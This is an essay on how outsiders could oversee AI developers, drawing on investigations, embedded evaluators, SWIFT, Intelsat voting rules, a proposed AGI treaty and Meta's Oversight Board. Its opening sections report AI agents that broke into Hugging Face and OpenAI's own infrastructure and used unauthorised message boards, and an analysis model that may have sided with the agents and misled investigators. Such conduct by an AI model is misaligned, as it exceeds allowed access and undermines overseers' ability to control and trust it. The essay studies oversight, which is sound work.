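Employees can warn others about such decisions, but they risk their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), apparently a reprint of a CNBC report, says that two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni writes that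 former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, an inspector who depends on conversations with staff will learn less, whoever is right about the dismissals.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and on what terms

The best-documented outside investigation of an AI developer so far followed the July attack. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

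They read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, lists what fell outside the agreement, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. The investigators also did not examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, or their break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. A body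 deciding whether OpenAI could safely keep running such agents would want to know most of this.

OpenAI also supplied the data. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. In their second private report, they wrote that this selection was incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search. They estimated that the final set covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the main message board that week. The investigators got better access by asking, but they had no power to require it.

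Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR admits that the model sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was examining, and that the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A permanent inspectorate would need its own trustworthy analysis model or far more time.

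OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, apart from the redactions they marked. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Investigators who need to be invited back will write more gently than those with a right of access. In a footnote, the investigators write that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

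OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting investigators at a busy time, when the result was likely to be embarrassing. But two experts quoted by Common Dreams point out that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". The experts want a US federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information. The European Commission already had the power to demand answers from the company.

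METR has proposed making such investigations routine. Companies would log every incident of this kind and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to the German news site The Decoder. The investigators would try to establish why the model misbehaved and how its training led to it.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access to its models and records, so it does not have to wait for an incident. In a trial in February and March, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In another trial, from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on devices that never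 left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to independently disclose what it removed.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. They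 are right to worry, because a consulting firm that publishes a damning report about a client may lose its other business with that client as well as the evaluation contract.

The arrangement with METR is much better. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what its own risk teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. They can also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether they agree. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages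 its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the team to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, which is generous to Anthropic because a bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but finds that the access falls well short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

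| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | The public, with limited redactions |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Training, deployment and safety practices | Rules still unsettled when Anthropic named it |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against the company | The public, in two reports with redactions |
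| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | Not specified in the announcement |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of the company's alignment tests | OpenAI, and the public except for internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |

Under Apollo's terms, its team of six, who will work inside OpenAI for four months, may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI against gossip but also gives it a say over what counts as a finding. thezvi reports that all three dismissed employees think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. OpenAI says it developed the rules with the evaluators' input to balance deep access with security and confidentiality,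 and that there is no settled standard yet for such work. It also plans to give Transluce broader access early in 2027.

None of these evaluators has any power over the developer, and neither company has announced that any of them will report to a government or an international body. They answer to their own organisations, to the company under their contracts, and to the public as far as they can publish. METR has some financial independence. It accepts no payment for this work, though it accepts access and free use of models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, according to METR's *Updates*.

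METR has used that independence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems that automate research, and publicly concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, a survey of Anthropic's staff was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall level of risk. Anthropic was free to ignore this, but it let METR review the same part of its next report, in November, and gave METR's staff much closer access in between. It might have been less open to review if it had expected a bad one to block its next model.

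### Wide access and little power: SWIFT

The central banks that oversee SWIFT have relied on persuasion for more than 25 years. SWIFT carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions in over 200 countries. It holds no money, but no other network has comparable reach, and a bank without it has great difficulty making international payments. It is a cooperative under Belgian law, owned by its members.

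The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight because SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium. It works with the other central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, and with the European Central Bank. A wider forum, which includes the central banks of China and India, has met since 2012. The overseers can read SWIFT's board papers, audit reports and incident reports, and they question its managers and security staff several times a year. But they have traditionally had no power to fine SWIFT or order it to change a system, and their main tool is what they call "moral suasion".

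In 2007 SWIFT's overseers published five expectations, covering risk management, information security, resilience, technology planning and communication with users. SWIFT agreed to assess itself against them, and the overseers examine the results and recommend changes. This gives the overseers a say in technical plans before SWIFT has spent the money.

The hardest test came in February 2016, when thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT connection to send fraudulent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They stole $81 million. Although SWIFT's own network had worked properly, it set up a security programme that year with mandatory controls for its customers' computers. Every customer must declare each year whether it complies, and SWIFT can report those that do not to their supervisors. The overseers urged SWIFT on and monitored its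 progress, but SWIFT's owners also had a reason to act, because they are banks that stood to lose money in another theft.

This shared interest probably explains why SWIFT is so open. What the central banks want would usually suit SWIFT's owners too (in Aghion and Tirole's terms, β is high), and SWIFT risks little by sharing information with overseers who cannot overrule it. If it stopped cooperating, many of the same central banks could put pressure on the banks that own it, so they do not rely on persuasion alone. An AI developer's shareholders are mostly not the people who depend on its models, and they would lose much more if an overseer persuaded the company to delay a release.

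Persuasion has also left serious gaps. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's payment records, including those of Europeans, to trace terrorist funds. SWIFT told its overseers in 2002. They considered this a matter of privacy and law enforcement, outside their responsibility for financial stability, and kept the information confidential. The public learned of the subpoenas from American newspapers in June 2006. The overseers had known about them for four years, but under their mandate they had no reason to act and no way to tell anyone who might have acted.

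The European Union used binding laws, not SWIFT's overseers, to cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT in 2012 and Russian banks in 2022. SWIFT complied because it is a Belgian company and therefore subject to EU law.

An AI body that had both SWIFT-style access and the power to reverse decisions would have to keep the developer willing to talk. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an overseer can do this by building a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, even when it knows enough to improve smaller decisions. A short list of reserved decisions would help, because the developer could then discuss everything else without fearing that the body would use what it learned to overrule the company.

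## Votes and vetoes: Intelsat and the AI proposals built on it

A review body needs enough votes, as well as enough information, to overrule a developer. The developer's host state will probably want a large share of those votes before it joins, because it has the most to give up. The United States made such a bargain in 1964, when it founded Intelsat with its allies and kept a majority of the votes. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) recommends Intelsat's early years as a model for developing AGI jointly, and Forethought's 2026 proposal draws heavily on them. Under both proposals, America's partners can block important decisions but cannot reverse one that the United States wants to keep.

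### Comsat and its committee

In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The government wanted a quick success in the space race with the Soviet Union. It also wanted satellites that would serve poor countries, and it did not expect AT&T, the telephone company, which was planning its own network, to provide them. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the United States had the technology and the money to build the system alone. But imposing a system on other countries would have been poor propaganda, and foreign governments had to agree to ground stations on their territory.

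The interim treaty that the founders signed in August 1964 (UK Treaty Series, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966) put a committee of the investors' representatives in charge of the satellites and made Comsat the manager under the committee's direction. Comsat drew up the plans and carried out the committee's decisions. It also cast the American vote, which made up most of the total. Pelton, who worked for Comsat's vice president, John Johnson, at the time, writes in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that Johnson chaired the committee.

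Each Intelsat member had one vote for each percentage point of its share of the costs. The negotiators had based these shares on international telephone traffic. Countries that joined later could together take up to 17% of the votes, and existing members' shares shrank in proportion.

| Members | Votes at the start | Votes with newcomers at their limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Comsat) | 61.0 | 50.6 |
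| Britain, France and West Germany | 20.6 | 17.1 |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |

MacAskill and Hadshar give the American share as 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent. Newcomers could reduce the American share to 83% of its original size, and 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%, less than half. The treaty's annex lists the share as 61.0%, and 83% of that is 50.6%. The treaty does not state a minimum, but one follows from the limit on newcomers. The difference matters because with 49.9% Comsat could have lost an ordinary vote to a united opposition.

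Comsat held 61% of the votes on Intelsat's committee. The committee tried to act unanimously, but if that failed it decided ordinary business by a majority of the votes cast, so Comsat could win any such vote alone. Britain's 8.4 votes then had no more effect on the result than the Vatican's 0.05. The other members could not even meet without Comsat, because a quorum initially required 69.5 votes and they had 39 between them. Richard Colino, who joined Comsat in 1965 to coordinate its policy on the committee, described its position as an "absolute veto on all decisions" in Seavey's *Interview with Richard Colino* (1985).

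Even so, the company hesitated to accept a committee. Colino recounts, at second hand, that in June 1964 some members of Comsat's board wanted to delay the agreements until shareholders had elected proper directors. The government had to send National Guard planes to bring in enough board members for a quorum. Comsat's chairman, Leo Welch, then told its president that both of them would resign unless the board endorsed the agreements, and the board gave way. An AI company might well be harder to persuade, especially if it could not expect a majority of the votes.

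### The fourteen decisions

The partners were protected because Comsat needed some of their votes for fourteen listed decisions. These included the type of satellite, the budget, the launches, the price of using the system, every contract worth more than $500,000, and Comsat's own fee for managing the system.

To pass one of these decisions, its supporters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, which at the start meant 73.5. Opponents with more than 26.5 votes, known as a blocking minority, could stop it. Britain, France and West Germany together had 20.6 votes, so they needed about six more to block a decision.

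For some of the fourteen matters, the margin fell from 12.5 votes to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. These were the choice of satellite for the first global system, and particular budget items, contracts and launches in the first two phases of the programme. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes. The United States had insisted on bringing them into the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans, who bargained as a bloc. With their support, the United States could pass a decision after 60 days even if all of Europe objected. The Europeans could delay Comsat until then, but they needed at least one of the three to block it permanently.

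The partners' veto also weakened as Intelsat grew, because Comsat still needed only 12.5 votes beyond its own while the partners' share of the vote shrank. Once newcomers held 17%, Comsat could have obtained all the extra votes it needed from them, even if all 18 original partners had objected. Anyone designing a body that will admit members in stages should work out who could block a decision at each stage.

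### Stopping a decision and undoing one

Suppose Comsat had signed a $400,000 contract with a firm that the Europeans considered incompetent. Comsat did not need the committee's approval for a contract of that size. The committee could direct Comsat to choose another firm, but only by a majority vote, and Comsat had the majority. The partners could not use their veto because there was no proposal for them to reject.

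The committee's one explicit power to correct Comsat afterwards was to review what the company had spent on the system and adjust the accounts. But an adjustment was one of the fourteen decisions that needed 73.5 votes, and the partners had 39, so they could not make one without Comsat's support. The same threshold let the partners block new contracts, but they had to accept those Comsat already had when the treaty opened for signature, including the one for Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite.

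The same problem arises wherever one member has a large share of the votes. Let s be that member's share and t the share needed to pass a decision. The other members can block its proposals if s < t, and they can overrule it if 1 − s ≥ t. Raising t makes it easier for them to block its proposals but harder to overrule it.

| Largest member's share (s) | Share needed (t) | Can the others stop its proposals? | Can they overrule it? |
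|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | More than half | No | No |
| 61% | 73.5% | Yes | No |
| 40% | More than half | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | Two-thirds | Yes | No |
| 30% | Two-thirds | Yes | Yes |

A two-thirds majority rule can restrain a dominant developer when its decisions need approval in advance. The rule suits a decision to release a model's weights, because only a veto beforehand is of any use. But if the developer has already cut off a country's access, or has trained a model to favour its own government, the rule protects the developer, because the other members need two-thirds of the votes to change anything.

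Some of the partners' rights did not depend on a vote. Any representative could demand the information they needed to do their job, and committee members could inspect Comsat's books. The treaty also provided for a tribunal to settle legal disputes, though the tribunal could not have ruled on whether a lawful decision was wise. For Comsat's daily decisions, these rights were probably more useful than the vetoes.

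### Did the committee ever overrule Comsat?

The committee is not known to have forced Comsat to reverse a decision, and under the voting rules it could not have done so. Pelton describes the first serious dispute, which Comsat won. NASA wanted a satellite quickly to support its crewed space flights and offered to pay for it. Reinhold Steiner, the Swiss representative, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use. After a heated discussion, Johnson persuaded the committee to build NASA's satellite first.

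Pelton recalls that Comsat needed the agreement of at least three other members, whatever their shares. The treaty has no such rule and bases decisions only on votes, so he may be remembering the committee's practice or a later agreement. Under either rule, Switzerland could not have stopped the project with its 2 votes.

MacAskill and Hadshar note that in practice the committee took most decisions unanimously. Comsat may have listened to its partners and dropped or changed proposals that would have failed. The partners may also have seen no point in voting against a company that would win anyway. Probably both happened, but the unanimous votes cannot show which was more common.

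The partners also had fewer reasons to fight than an AI developer's critics might have. Comsat and its partners all wanted cheap and reliable satellites, although they disagreed about who should build them. Early Bird launched in April 1965, and the system covered every continent by 1969. The annual charge for a telephone circuit started at $64,000 and halved within a few years, according to Pelton. Intelsat therefore shows that a minority can be content with an operator it cannot overrule if the operator mostly does what the minority wants.

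### How the Americans gave up their majority

The interim treaty required the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, which it did in February 1969. The papers the partners submitted, listed in the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *List of Documents* (1969), show their main interests. Canada, West Germany and India submitted joint proposals on the management body and on voting. Britain and Switzerland also submitted papers on who should manage the system, as did Belgium and France jointly. Japan and Australia later proposed a compromise, and in May 1971 the delegates agreed on a text, which came into force in February 1973.

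Intelsat's own staff took over management from Comsat in a transition that lasted until 1979. The new chief executive, the Director General, answered to a Board of Governors, which could dismiss him for cause. Article IX of the agreement (INTELSAT, 1971) capped each governor's share of the votes at 40%, however much the governor's country used the system, and divided any excess equally among the other governors.

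The cap left the other members with 60% of the votes, too few to overrule the United States, because the new board needed two-thirds for any decision of substance. But the agreement also let all the governors except three take a decision, regardless of how many votes they represented. The board was to have about 20 governors, plus up to five for groups of smaller members. On a board of 20, any 17 of the others could therefore overrule the United States, which needed three allies to stop them. Those 17 also made a quorum, so the United States could not prevent a vote by staying away.

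This override let Intelsat reverse a decision against the will of its largest member, which it could not do under the interim treaty. The agreement also created an assembly in which every state had one vote, but for the most part it could only make recommendations to the board. American officials had been wary of giving such a body real power because it might decide against the largest users.

The United States accepted all this because it had planned for it. MacAskill and Hadshar explain that both sides expected the US lead in satellites to shrink, which would improve Europe's bargaining position. The United States wanted control early, when the most important technical choices came up, and in exchange it promised to renegotiate. By 1971 it had the kind of satellite it wanted and a system that covered the world. Its partners could also withdraw at three months' notice, and without them there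 would have been no single global system.

The treaty aimed for permanent arrangements by January 1970, but the interim rules stayed in force until new ones replaced them. Comsat therefore kept its majority for three years after the target date. The delay did little harm, but a less cooperative government could have drawn out the talks for much longer.

A dominant AI developer would make this bargain harder to repeat. If the developer's advantage kept growing, its host state would be giving up power just as that power became more valuable. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. But they also point out that the country depends on its allies far more in AI than it did in satellites, above all for chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. This gives the allies some influence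 that does not depend on votes, at least until the United States can make the chips and machines itself.

Forethought's draft treaty is also an interim arrangement. Its members would agree on permanent rules within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Five years may be far too long, because if AGI made its owner as powerful as feared in the proposal, the other members would be negotiating voting rules with a country that no longer needed their cooperation.

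### Who can pass and who can block under Forethought's rules

The proposal, which MacAskill wrote alone, would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52% of the equity, and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, mainly those that train no frontier models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

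Votes would follow equity, so the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

If every share carried a vote, the United States would need nearly 15 more percentage points to pass a major decision. All nine founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass it even if every other country objected. Any four founders could block a decision, even if they held only 7 or 8% of the equity between them. The partners would therefore have a strong veto over decisions such as deploying a model or releasing its weights.

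But companies that bought equity would get no votes, so the American share of the votes could be well above 52%. The draft also does not make clear whether countries in good standing that have not joined could vote with their 10%.

| Who has bought the 23% for sale | US share of votes if the 10% carries votes | US share of votes if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet, or only companies | 67.5% | 77.6% |
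| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Only countries | 52.0% | 57.8% |

In the first row, the United States has more than two-thirds of the votes by itself. Only the founders' test would stop it from deciding everything alone, but that test appears in the proposal's summary and not in the draft treaty at the end. The omission is probably an oversight, but if states signed the treaty as drafted, the United States could from the start deploy models, release weights and even amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. The treaty therefore needs to include the founders' test, and the amendment clause should protect that test.

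None of these rules would let the other members reverse a decision over the objection of the United States. Suppose the board approves a model, and a year later the model turns out to give foreign governments advice that favours American firms. Even if all eight other founders and every other member wanted to withdraw it, they would have at most 48% of the votes, which is less than even a simple majority. They could not punish the United States for breaking the rules either, because the draft treaty lists the enforcement of its agreements among the major decisions, which the United States can veto.

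MacAskill acknowledges that the United States would control ordinary decisions. He argues that it would not join on worse terms, and that without a joint project it would probably dominate AI anyway. This is a good argument for accepting 52% in an interim agreement. It does not show that the members need the same voting rule for stopping a model as for starting one, and the proposal does not discuss the difference. The proposal relies on physical remedies for outright defiance, namely kill switches and dividing the encrypted weights among the founders, which do not require a majority vote.

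MacAskill says the specifics of the proposal are almost certainly wrong, calls the small group of founders unjust to most of the world's population, and worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power. He has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems safe. In their earlier paper, he and Hadshar left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage. A review body would face the same problem with a dominant developer.

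One reader of that paper objected that a project with many member countries could hardly keep its technology from spreading. The authors replied that limited membership and strict security would help, that members would have less reason to build rival systems, and that some spread might even be good because it would disperse power. But limiting membership also weakens review, because the largest member can more easily put pressure on each of the others when there are fewer independent members.

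### Taking the interested party out of the vote

The obvious remedy is to bar the United States from voting on its own developer's decisions. In Forethought's scheme, that would leave 48% of the votes. Reversing a decision would take 32 of those 48 percentage points and the consent of six of the eight remaining founders. Requiring the founders' consent would make the voting bar easier for the United States to accept, because its closest allies would have to agree before anyone could overrule an American company.

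Excluding American votes when the United States has an interest in a case would also make other large members more powerful. Forethought wants China to be able to join and buy equity. If China bought 17 of the 23 points for sale, it could block any reversal by itself whenever the American votes didn't count. The members would also have to decide when the United States had an interest. Since the developer would probably be American, the other members could claim that the United States always had one. The 1971 Intelsat agreement settled a similar question sensibly. The chairman decided whether a matter was procedural or substantive, and two-thirds of the governors present, with one vote each, could overrule him.

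A rule that excludes the interested party from a vote but requires everyone else to agree still lets one ally protect that party. The European Union uses such a rule to decide whether a member has seriously breached its basic values. After the European Commission started a case against Poland in 2017, Hungary promised to block it, and the EU never imposed sanctions under the rule.

The Baruch Plan was the most ambitious attempt to abolish a veto. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would inspect every country. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system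 was working.

The Soviet Union rejected the plan. It wanted a ban on nuclear weapons and the destruction of existing ones first, and it insisted on keeping its veto. That December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could still veto it, and the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

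The Baruch Plan also failed for reasons other than the veto. The Soviet leadership had its own bomb programme, disliked foreign inspectors, and did not want to leave the Americans with a monopoly in the meantime. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch based his plan, thought the provisions on punishment added nothing useful and would put the Russians off. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to confront it, and a voting rule would not make that decision easier.

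In 1946 the United States, which had a monopoly on atomic weapons, offered to abolish the veto. This carried little risk for it, because most members of the United Nations were on its side. If an American AI developer were dominant, the United States would be in the position the Soviet Union was in then, asked to accept the judgement of a majority it did not trust. It seems unlikely to agree to a general ban on vetoes, though it might accept one limited to a few decisions, with its allies as the judges.

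### Suspension, renewal and an override

Another remedy is to let a minority suspend a decision for a limited time. Any four founders might be able to halt a decision for 30 days while the board examined it, and the United States could not outvote them during that time. The decision would then take effect again unless the developer had changed its mind. For a crisis as short as the one in June, this could be as effective as reversing the decision. But the four could also use suspensions to extract favours, so each decision should be open to suspension only once.

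A third approach is to change what happens in a deadlock, as the World Trade Organization did for rulings on trade disputes. Under the older system, a ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing state could block it. Since 1995, rulings have taken effect unless every member, including the winner, rejects them, so the loser can no longer block a ruling alone. But a powerful state that loses its veto over one decision will look for another decision it can still veto. The appointment of appeal judges still needed everyone's consent, and the United States withheld it, so the Appellate Body ran out of members.

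An AI body could apply the idea by approving a model for only six months at a time. To keep the model in use, the developer would need the same two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders as before. Four founders could then reverse an earlier approval by refusing to renew it, as well as block a new one. But this would let four small countries demand concessions twice a year by threatening to end approval of a system that hospitals everywhere relied on. If a renewal failed, the developer should therefore have to return to the last version the board had approved, rather than shut the service down.

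The fourth remedy copies Intelsat's 1971 override. On a board of nine founders, "all but three" would mean only six, a much lower threshold than Intelsat's 17 out of 20. Requiring all but one would be closer to the original. The eight founders other than the United States could then reverse a decision together, whatever their share of the votes, but the United States could block the reversal if one of them sided with it.

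| Remedy | What it takes to undo a decision | Who can prevent it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's rules as they stand | A majority or two-thirds of the votes | The United States alone | No reversal against the United States |
| Excluding the United States | 32 of 48 points and six of eight founders | Three founders, or members with more than 16 points | The United States would probably refuse |
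| Suspension by a minority | Four founders | Nobody, until the time runs out | The decision then resumes |
| Approval that expires | Four founders refusing to renew | Nobody | Small members can demand concessions |
| Override by all founders but one | Eight of nine founders | The United States with one ally | Pressure on the weakest ally |

The override has the best chance of acceptance, because the United States has agreed to something like it before. It would work only in flagrant cases, when even America's closest friends objected, but those are the cases in which a reversal matters most. Suspension would complement it, since eight governments would need time to agree. The rule's weakness is that all eight must agree, so the United States could keep a decision in force by winning over just one of them, and New Zealand or the Netherlands would find it hard to refuse.

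## Appeals to an outside panel: the Oversight Board and ICANN

Eight governments voting together might overrule a developer, but a single user whom the company has cut off could hardly persuade them to try. In an appeal to an outside panel, someone complains about a decision, and a few people who work for neither side judge whether it broke the rules, with no need for a vote of states. Two organisations with users in almost every country have such panels: Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which runs the internet's naming system.

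### How a case goes through the Oversight Board

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested a structure "almost like a Supreme Court" for Facebook, according to Lawfare's *General Documents*. The Oversight Board began work in 2020. Its 21 members, many of them lawyers and academics, review Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up.

One recent case concerned an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva, which Meta had removed from Instagram. The user had to appeal to Meta first, because the Oversight Board (2024) only accepts appeals from people who have exhausted the company's own process. Meta can also refer cases to the Board. A committee of Board members selects a few cases, mostly difficult ones that could affect many other users. A panel of five then reviews each case, according to Axios' *Facebook unveils charter for its global content oversight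 board* (2019), and considers whether Meta followed its own rules, values and human rights commitments.

When the Board raised the case of the video with Meta, the company reversed its decision and restored the post with a warning screen, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The Board calls this kind of early resolution a summary decision. A standard decision can take 90 days, and an expedited decision, used for emergencies, can take up to 30.

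When the Board overturns a decision, Meta has seven days to act on the post, according to Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board’s First Decisions* (2021). Meta also applies the ruling to identical posts in a similar context "when feasible", according to its *Further asked questions*. Meta took on these duties voluntarily, and they do not apply if carrying out the ruling could break the law. A similar panel at Anthropic therefore could not have restored Fable in June 2026.

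The Oversight Board's recommendations on Meta's rules are advisory. Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days, according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

Meta funds the Board through a Delaware trust it set up in 2019 with an initial $130 million. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot punish the Board for a ruling by taking back money already paid in. But Meta is the only contributor, and it decides whether to add more. It added $30 million in 2024, enough to fund the Board through 2027. In May 2026 it extended the funding through 2028, as Board co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*. The new money came to $13 million, and Meta had considered dropping the Board, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, which cites Reuters and Platformer.

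### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. It made 32 standard decisions, 31 summary decisions and 2 expedited ones.

Meta makes far more decisions than that. In January 2025, the company said that it had removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Even at a million removals a day and one mistake in ten, Meta would wrongly remove 36.5 million posts a year. That is more than half a million mistakes for every case the Board decided, not counting harmful posts that Meta wrongly left up.

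The annual report does not give the number of decisions the Board overturned, but Meta's original decision did not stand in at least 31 of the 65 cases. Those 31 were summary cases, in which Meta reversed itself after the Board picked the case. This effect of review is useful and takes the Board little work, but it helps only the people whose cases the Board picks. The figure also does not mean that Meta gets half of its decisions wrong, since the Board looks for doubtful ones.

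Appeals Centre Europe handles far more cases. It is one of the outside bodies certified under the European Union's Digital Services Act to hear disputes between platforms and users in the EU. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). When it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. But platforms are not legally required to follow its decisions, and they rarely give it the content it needs to judge account suspensions. An appeals panel for AI would need a right to the evidence, because a developer could otherwise defeat most complaints by withholding it.

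Appeals also come unevenly from around the world. In 2024, 58% of appeals to the Oversight Board came from the United States, Canada and Europe, and only 7% from Central and South Asia, although India has more Facebook users than any other country. To appeal, people have to know that a panel exists and have some hope that it will listen to them.

### The Trump suspension

Facebook itself, rather than a user, brought the Board's most famous case. On 7 January 2021, the day after the attack on the US Capitol, the company suspended Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely, and two weeks later it asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not include an indefinite penalty. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty from its rules. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and restored the accounts in early 2023.

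The Board thus made the company follow its own rules in a case of global importance, but let it decide the length of the penalty. The Board also failed to get all the information it wanted. Facebook refused to answer seven of its 46 questions and answered two only in part. The Board had wanted to know, among other things, whether the platform's design had amplified Trump's posts. Facebook later told the Board that its special treatment of prominent accounts affected only a small number of decisions. After *The Wall Street Journal* revealed how large the programme was, Facebook conceded that this statement could have been misleading.

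Ordinary users whose accounts Meta disables have had no comparable review. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026) reports that the Board first took up Meta's approach to disabling accounts in late 2025. Meta had again referred the case, which concerned someone who had threatened a journalist. The Board's ruling in June 2026 called for a fair appeals process, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* reports that it is too soon to say whether users will ever be able to appeal suspensions as they can appeal the removal of a post. This is a serious gap in the precedent, because suspending an account is the closest thing Meta does to an AI developer refusing access.

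### When Meta changes its rules

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with community notes, which users write and rate. It also relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Meta had not asked the Board for an advisory opinion on either change. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* recounts that the Board criticised the company in April for acting hastily, but the Board had no power to suspend the new rules.

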